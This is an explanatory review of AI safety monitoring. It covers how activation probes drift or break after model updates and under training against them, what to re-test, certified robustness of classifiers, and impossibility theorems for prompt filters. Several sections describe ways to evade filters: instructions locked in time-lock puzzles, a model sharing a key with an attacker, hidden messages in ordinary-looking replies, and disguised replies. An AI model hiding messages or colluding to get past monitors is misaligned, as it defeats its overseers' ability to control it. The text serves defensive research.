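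For example, suppose a probe reads only the first of two numbers in an activation. Before an update, harmful and harmless prompts differ on average by (3, 0). Afterwards, they differ by (3, 2). The direction of this difference has rotated by 34°, but the number the probe reads still differs by 3 on average.

Some of the probes' faults also persisted after the model changed. On a second set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

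Another approach is to build probes that are unaffected by rotation. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred fixed examples. If an update rotates the whole space, these angles stay the same. Such probes held up better than standard ones after updates. They also worked on different models, though less well. A probe for unsafe replies had an AUROC of about 0.86 on a new model, compared with 0.95 for probes trained and tested on the same model.

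### When training uses the probe's score

None of these updates used the probe in training. If a developer uses the probe's score as a training signal, for example to make replies less harmful, training favours any change that lowers the score, including changes that affect the score more than the model's behaviour.

Libon and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, reported in September that a probe kept fixed during such training became unreliable, while a newly trained one could read harmfulness about as well as before. In November, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, returned to the same setting and compared three probes at the same layer:

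- The old probe keeps the weights it had before training.
- A linear refit has new weights, learned from labelled examples on the trained model.
- A nonlinear refit is also new, and can draw a curved boundary.

If only the old probe fails, harmfulness is still linearly readable but along a different direction. If the linear refit also fails but the nonlinear one works, the layer still contains the information, but no flat boundary can separate harmful from harmless. If all three fail, the information may be gone from that layer, though another layer could still contain it.

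The old harmfulness probe failed as the model changed, but refitted linear probes still worked. Within 50 training updates, the old probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, while a linear refit reached 0.84 to 0.86. After 400 updates of a Mistral model, the old probe scored 0.30 and linear refits scored 0.83 to 0.87. Nonlinear refits added only 0.02 to 0.04, about as much as in a model trained without a harm penalty, so there is little sign that training made the representation of harmfulness nonlinear.

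At 0.30, the old probe ranked a harmful answer below a harmless one 70% of the time, so it would have misled an operator relying on it about which answers to review. The fall can't be due to the model writing safer replies, because the researchers tested every version on the same 1,000 written answers.

Using a probe's score in training doesn't always have this effect. When the score only influenced which replies the training rewarded, the old probe's AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. It was 0.84 even in one such run where the harmfulness direction rotated by about 50°, which agrees with what Tsatsos found for ordinary updates.

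These are single runs on two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. A linear refit is also not always enough. In an image model, Fel and colleagues erased the linear trace of a photo's background at one layer and kept training. At that layer, the old probe fell to 0.44 and a linear refit to 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98.

### Gradual drift or sudden jumps?

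In their LessWrong study, Maruyama and Pace tracked harmfulness directions over a much longer stretch of training. They computed a direction at each of 39 checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo 3 7B, from its random initial weights to the finished chat model, and measured the angles between the directions.

Neighbouring checkpoints had similar directions, and checkpoints further apart had less similar ones, as one would expect from gradual drift. But the checkpoints also fell into three blocks: most of pretraining, late pretraining, and the training that turns the base model into a chat model. Directions were similar within a block and much less similar across blocks, and the break between the base model and the first chat version was especially clear.

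This evidence doesn't show whether the representation jumps or drifts smoothly, adding up to a large change over a training stage. There were no checkpoints partway through the chat training stages, so the two would look the same, and the gaps between pretraining checkpoints grew from 1,000 steps to 100,000. An operator who receives only finished versions would see a jump either way.

The directions for all seven harm categories changed in nearly the same pattern, and the average activation on harmless prompts shifted at the same checkpoints. Most of the movement therefore seems to be a shift of the whole activation space, with little specific to harm. That may be why a single map fitted on unlabelled prompts can repair so many probes.

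Directions from the first 10,000 steps worked throughout pretraining but got much worse in the chat models, while those from about 80,000 steps onwards kept working to the end. The test prompts shared a lot of vocabulary with the training prompts, so these results probably overstate how well the directions work.

Newly fitted probes tend to be more accurate the longer a model has trained. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted probes to different checkpoints of the same model to tell true statements from false ones. Their error fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.111 in the released base model, and chat training lowered it further. An old probe can therefore become less accurate than a new one would be, even if its own accuracy hasn't changed.

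### What to re-test after an update

The false-positive rate is the easiest to check, since it takes only stored harmless prompts and no new labels. Shire and Kim tested this by counting how many of these prompts the old threshold flagged before and after an update. The count detected 94% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on AUROC detected 2%. The stored prompts have to resemble real traffic, including the requests from biologists and security researchers that monitors most often flag by mistake.

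Measuring how many harmful prompts the probe now misses requires scoring labelled harmful prompts at the new threshold, because harmless prompts can't show this. In the Mistral update with the 15% false-positive rate, the probe caught 35.1% of harmful prompts after the threshold was reset, compared with 39.6% before the update. The labelled set should include reworded requests and matched pairs, because a probe can lose accuracy on those while keeping it on easy cases.

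Comparing the old probe with a linear probe refitted on the new model is useful. If the refitted probe does much better, the old one is out of date and the refitted one can replace it. This comparison is essential after any training that used a probe's score, and its labels have to come from people or a separate judge, not the old probe.

The model's own refusals also need re-testing, because later versions aren't always safer. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) followed OLMo 3 7B through its training stages. On one benchmark, the share of unsafe answers fell from 39.0% in the base model to below 3.9% after the first stage of chat training. The second stage raised the share, which was 3.9% in the final chat model.

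Small declines in the model's refusals and the monitor's accuracy multiply. Suppose a model answers 4% of harmful requests and its monitor misses 25% of those, so 1% get through. If an update doubles both figures, 4% get through. Testing the model and the monitor separately could also miss a change in how much their errors overlap, so the final test should run them together.

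## Can a safety classifier be proved to have no gaps?

Re-testing after each update can reveal gaps in a monitor, but it can't show that none remain, because nobody can test every prompt. A proof could cover every input in some region, including untested ones. Researchers have worked on such proofs for neural networks for about ten years, mostly for image classifiers. Others have proved that some guarantees for language models are impossible.

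### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A classifier is guaranteed to keep its answer for any shift in the input smaller than its margin divided by its Lipschitz constant L, so a large margin guarantees little if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same picture. The ordinary one had a margin of 10.2, but a well-aimed shift of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero. The other, built to have L = 1, was guaranteed to keep its answer for any shift of up to about 0.24.

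The product of the layers' constants is a loose bound on L because it doesn't account for one layer undoing another's magnification. Suppose one layer turns (x, y) into (10x, 0.1y) and the next turns (x, y) into (0.1x, 10y). Each can magnify a change tenfold, so the product is 100. Together they return the original point, so the true constant is 1, and the guaranteed radius is 100 times too small. Exact methods avoid this problem, but Luo and colleagues note that such methods work only for small networks.

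The alternative is to control L from the start. If no layer can magnify a change, L for the whole network is at most 1, and a single run gives the answer and its radius. Training then has to produce large margins, which takes a lot of data. On a standard collection of small images, doubling the training set raised the share of images classified correctly with a guarantee by only about 5%.

Transformers are harder still to certify because of attention. One of the tighter bounds that Luo and colleagues review grows roughly with the square of the size of the layer's input and the square root of the number of tokens. Making a prompt 100 times as long therefore multiplies the bound for each layer by about 10, and the product of the bounds over thirty layers by about 10³⁰. Some researchers have redesigned attention to lower these bounds, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified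 at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design common in image recognition. The text classifier with a certificate in edit distance is also convolutional.

### Certificates from noise

Randomised smoothing works with any classifier, including a transformer. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each and takes a vote. For a yes-or-no decision, the guaranteed radius is

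σ · Ψ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the majority answer. Ψ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, the radius is 0.64. Raising p to 99.9% extends it only to 1.55.

The operator has to estimate p from the votes. Even if every copy gets the same answer, it takes about 6,900 runs to be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.9%. That many runs may be practical for a linear probe, but not for a large classifier that checks every message. The operator also has to add the noise to vectors of numbers, so the radius doesn't translate directly into a number of changed words. SmoothLLM instead takes the majority result over altered copies of the text, but its certificate depends on an assumption about the jailbreak.

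The software that implements a correct theorem can also be faulty. If it underestimates L by half, every radius it reports is twice as large as it should be. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the certifier approved a model on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although changes within the certified distance could alter the model's answers.

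### A box around harmful activations

*Beyond Red-Teaming*, published in May 2026, avoids the difficulty with transformers by leaving most of the classifier out of the proof. Many classifiers end with a step that computes z = w·x + b from the final activation x and turns z into a score between 0 and 1. The score always rises with z, so studying z is enough.

The researchers collected the final activations of 10,000 prompts known to be toxic, drew a box around them, and checked whether the classifier would flag every point inside. The box gives each coordinate xᵢ a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ. Each coordinate can vary independently, so z is lowest at the corner where every coordinate has its own worst value:

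z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

If the classifier flags this corner, it flags every point in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the coordinates, however large the model is.

The team trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of activations. Every configuration had a gap, meaning that a box contained at least one point the classifier would not flag.

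### Gaps that no text may reach

A box can contain a gap even if the classifier misses no real prompts. Suppose the weights are (1, −1), the bias is 0, and the classifier flags anything with z above 0. Three harmful prompts have activations (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each gives z = 1, so the classifier flags all three. The box around them runs from 1 to 3 in the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 in the second. Its worst corner is (1, 2), where z is −1, so the box has a gap.

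But the three points lie on a line where the second number is always one less than the first. If harmful text only produces activations on that line, no harmful prompt reaches the corner. A box rotated to lie along the line has no width, and every point in it gives z = 1.

The researchers rotated their boxes to fit the data and still found gaps. Rotation may not be enough in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose z is 5 at the centre of a box, and each of 4,096 coordinates can raise or lower it by up to 0.02. A random point in the box almost always has a z between 3 and 7. At the worst corner, every coordinate lowers z by the full 0.02, so z is 5 − 82 = −77. A box like this fails the test even if the classifier flags every activation that real text produces.

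Some of the gaps were real, however. Among the 10,000 toxic prompts, each classifier's lowest score was far below its usual threshold: 0.070 against 0.48 for BERT, 0.002 against 0.37 for GPT-2 and 0.003 against 0.80 for Llama. A box drawn around a prompt that the classifier misses has a gap by definition, so those boxes would have failed regardless of their corners. Running the classifiers on the same prompts was enough to find these misses. Boxes drawn only around prompts that a classifier flags would better test whether the method can find anything new.

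Even a box without gaps might cover few future prompts. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of held-out toxic prompts, and the smaller boxes contained at most 28%. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but also many harmless prompts. A classifier that flags everything would pass all of these tests, so a certificate is useful only alongside a false-positive rate.

### Coverage instead of certainty

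The same paper also offers a probabilistic certificate. It fits one or more multidimensional bell curves to the toxic activations and calculates how much of the fitted distribution the classifier would flag. Since z is a linear function of the activation, it also follows a bell curve if the activation does. With mean m and standard deviation s, the share above a threshold t is

1 − Φ((t − m)/s)

where Φ(y) is the share of a standard bell curve below y. With several bell curves, the coverage is a weighted average of these shares.

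The table compares coverage with results on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. The optimal threshold best balances missed toxic prompts against flagged harmless ones. The stricter threshold is low enough to catch all 100 toxic prompts. For Llama, the two thresholds are the same.

| Classifier and threshold | Toxic prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, optimal | 86 | 6 | 55% |
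| BERT, stricter | 100 | 59 | 100% |
| GPT-2, optimal | 85 | 25 | 90% |
| GPT-2, stricter | 100 | 83 | 98% |
| Llama, both | 100 | 3 | 80% |

Coverage is a poor guide to which classifier is best. Llama made the fewest errors and had the highest AUROC (0.994), yet at the optimal threshold its coverage was lower than that of GPT-2, which had the lowest AUROC (0.823). BERT reached 100% coverage only at a stricter threshold of 0.13, where it flagged 59 of the 100 harmless prompts. Because coverage describes a fitted bell curve rather than real prompts, BERT could still miss toxic prompts at that threshold, and at least one of the 10,000 scored below it, at 0.070.

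Part of Llama's shortfall may come from treating the coordinates within each bell curve as independent. The researchers did this because Llama's activations have too many dimensions to estimate how all the coordinates vary together. In the three-point example, z is 1 at every point, so its standard deviation is 0. If we treat the coordinates as independent, ignoring that they rise together, we calculate a standard deviation of 1.15 and coverage of only 81%.

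All these certificates cover only the classifier's last step. They give no guarantee about how the earlier layers turn text into activations, so a reworded request could land outside the region. The researchers also trained their own classifiers and tested them only on toxicity, so their results are weak evidence about deployed classifiers that detect assistance with weapons or cyberattacks.

### Filters that run faster than the model

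*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a filter without gaps can exist. The paper considers a filter that reads a prompt and decides whether to pass it to a more powerful model. The filter's developers can query the model but can't see inside it. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, so it can't simply reject everything.

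Their main theorem shows that, for any source of innocent prompts that is varied enough, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts take about as long to produce as the innocent ones.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve, even with many processors in parallel. Cryptographers have several candidates, but the security of these puzzles rests on unproven assumptions. In the proof, the attacker locks a harmful instruction inside a puzzle and disguises the result as an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it and so can't tell the prompt from an innocent one.

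The theorem does not establish that every model has such prompts, because it relies on a model that Ball and colleagues constructed to look for hidden puzzles and solve them. They acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that flaws in cryptography have often seemed contrived until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 theft of over $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts that had once looked like a theoretical edge case.

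Two further theorems cover filters that may run longer than the model but still in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient algorithm. Both assume that the model cooperates with the attacker. In one, they share a secret key, and in the other, the model has a public key that anyone can use to send it hidden instructions. The filter can't read those instructions without breaking the encryption.

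The main theorem covers only filters that read the prompt. If the model solves the puzzle and then answers in plain language, a classifier that reads the reply can still catch it. The theorem also doesn't apply to a monitor that does as much computation as the model or has access to the model's internals. A probe reads activations that the model computes while or after solving the puzzle, so the hidden instruction might be visible there. Probes aren't guaranteed to work, because someone could build a model whose activations are hard to interpret, but they are worth combining with filters that read only text.

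### When only some readers can see the harm

Ball and colleagues also prove a theorem about filters that read both the prompt and the reply. The theorem covers replies whose harm is hard to judge, because a filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognise. They represent harm by an "oracle", a function that assigns a level of harm to every reply. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the oracle.

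The theorem states that for every model M, there exist another model M′ and a harm oracle H′ such that H′ rates the replies of M′ as harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish those replies from the replies of M. This holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. M′ hides messages in replies that look ordinary, and H′ rates each reply by its hidden message. This proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist.

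Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, object that the proof changes the definition of harm along with the model. Their framework requires a system to meet its specification when nobody is attacking it, so a model that sends secret harmful messages without being attacked already fails. They also point out that H′ must be able to read something that the filter cannot.

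This objection narrows what the theorem implies without refuting it. If a model and an accomplice can communicate in secret, a filter that reads ordinary text may never detect it. This matters if the model itself might be malicious, but less so when someone jailbreaks an ordinary model to get instructions in plain language, because the filter can read those instructions too.

Villa and colleagues also prove that if a model and a filter each meet their own requirements, including security against a given class of attacks, the combination meets both sets. The theorem supports building safeguards from separate parts, but it assumes that a good enough filter exists. Villa and colleagues accept that such a filter may have to be about as complex as the model, which is close to the view of Ball and colleagues.

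### Programs whose behaviour nobody can decide

An earlier impossibility result relies on the theory of computation instead of cryptography. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define "semantic censorship" as allowing or blocking text based on its meaning. Since language models can read and write programs, a semantic censor sometimes has to judge what a program would do.

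Rice's theorem shows that if some programs have a certain property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a program might run a computation and delete the user's files if the computation ever finishes. To decide whether the program is destructive, a classifier must work out whether the computation finishes, and no algorithm can do that for every computation.

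Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems. It concerns idealised computers with unlimited memory, while real computers and prompts are finite. The theorem also rules out only an algorithm that is right about every program. A censor could block every program that it can't show to be safe, and so never pass a dangerous one, though it would also block some safe ones. Antivirus software is subject to the same theoretical limit and still catches much malware.

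### Replies in disguise

Glukhov and colleagues' second theorem applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation a user describes, such as encryption, to its reply. It also assumes that the user may know how to undo any of these transformations, while the censor doesn't know which one is in use. Finally, it assumes that if a text is forbidden, a disguised version is also forbidden for anyone who can recover the original.

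Under these assumptions, the censor has to allow either every text or none. Suppose there are only four possible replies, with A and B harmless and C and D harmful. A user could have asked the model to swap A with C, in which case a reply of A conveys C. A censor that sees only A can't rule this out, so it has to forbid A. It has to forbid B for the same reason, since B could be swapped with D, and then no reply is allowed. The only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing.

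The argument treats a reply as forbidden if it could be a disguised harmful text, however unlikely. A practical classifier can estimate how likely that is. For example, a clear answer about pruning roses almost certainly hides nothing harmful. A classifier that also reads the prompt may detect a request for a transformation. A developer can also block replies that don't read like ordinary language, although this blocks some legitimate work with codes and data.

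The assumption about the model's abilities also goes beyond current evidence. Glukhov and colleagues note that models make mistakes when they transform text, but that tools for running code can remove this limitation. Claude Opus 4 also became less accurate when it disguised its replies. More capable models may lose less accuracy, so this protection could weaken over time.

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. That advice doesn't depend on the strict form of either theorem. A safety classifier can be useful even if someone can get around it, but developers should not rely on it alone.

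### Impossible in the worst case, useful on average

Even if a theorem proves that every filter fails on some input, a filter can still work on nearly all the inputs it receives. Suppose 1,000 people try to misuse a model, 990 of them in ordinary language and ten with a disguise that no filter can detect. A filter that catches 95% of the 990 stops about 940 people.

These averages depend on what attackers do. If someone turns the disguise into a downloadable tool and all 1,000 people use it, the same filter stops nobody. So although an impossibility theorem doesn't measure how well a filter works today, it is a reason not to assume that today's success rate will last.

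Reducing the probability of harm to exactly zero is also a misleading goal. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* that safety training usually makes harmful replies less likely without making them impossible, and that a filter with limited computation can't remove all the harmful replies that remain possible. But a probability above zero can be negligible. If each of the 200 tokens in a harmful reply has a probability of 0.1, the model writes that exact reply with a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰. A better goal is to reduce the total probability of all harmful replies to the prompts that people actually send.

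Dutt and colleagues tried to measure this with several simple filters around various current models. The rate of harmful replies fell as the filters made more queries, but levelled off above zero for every model and filter. This is weak evidence for a general limit, because they identified harm by keywords. A keyword test can count a warning about phishing as harmful and miss harmful advice worded unusually. Some of the filters also chose replies by keywords, so a better filter might have brought the rate down further.

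A notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on a "continuous-monitor-and-update" security model describes another impossibility proof. The proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteteness theorems, shows that no fixed set of guardrails withstands every adaptive attack. NIST therefore recommends that developers keep looking for weaknesses and updating their safeguards. The same proof applies to each updated set, so updating can't eliminate gaps, but it can make attackers start their search again.

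Operators can also prove a weaker guarantee by sampling. If a monitor flags all of 3,000 harmful exchanges drawn at random from past traffic, its operator can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 such exchanges. The sample is hard to collect because it has to be drawn from all harmful exchanges, including any the monitor would miss. If one in 10,000 exchanges is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 30 million to find 3,000. The guarantee would also cover only traffic like the sample, so the operator would need a new sample whenever attackers changed their methods.
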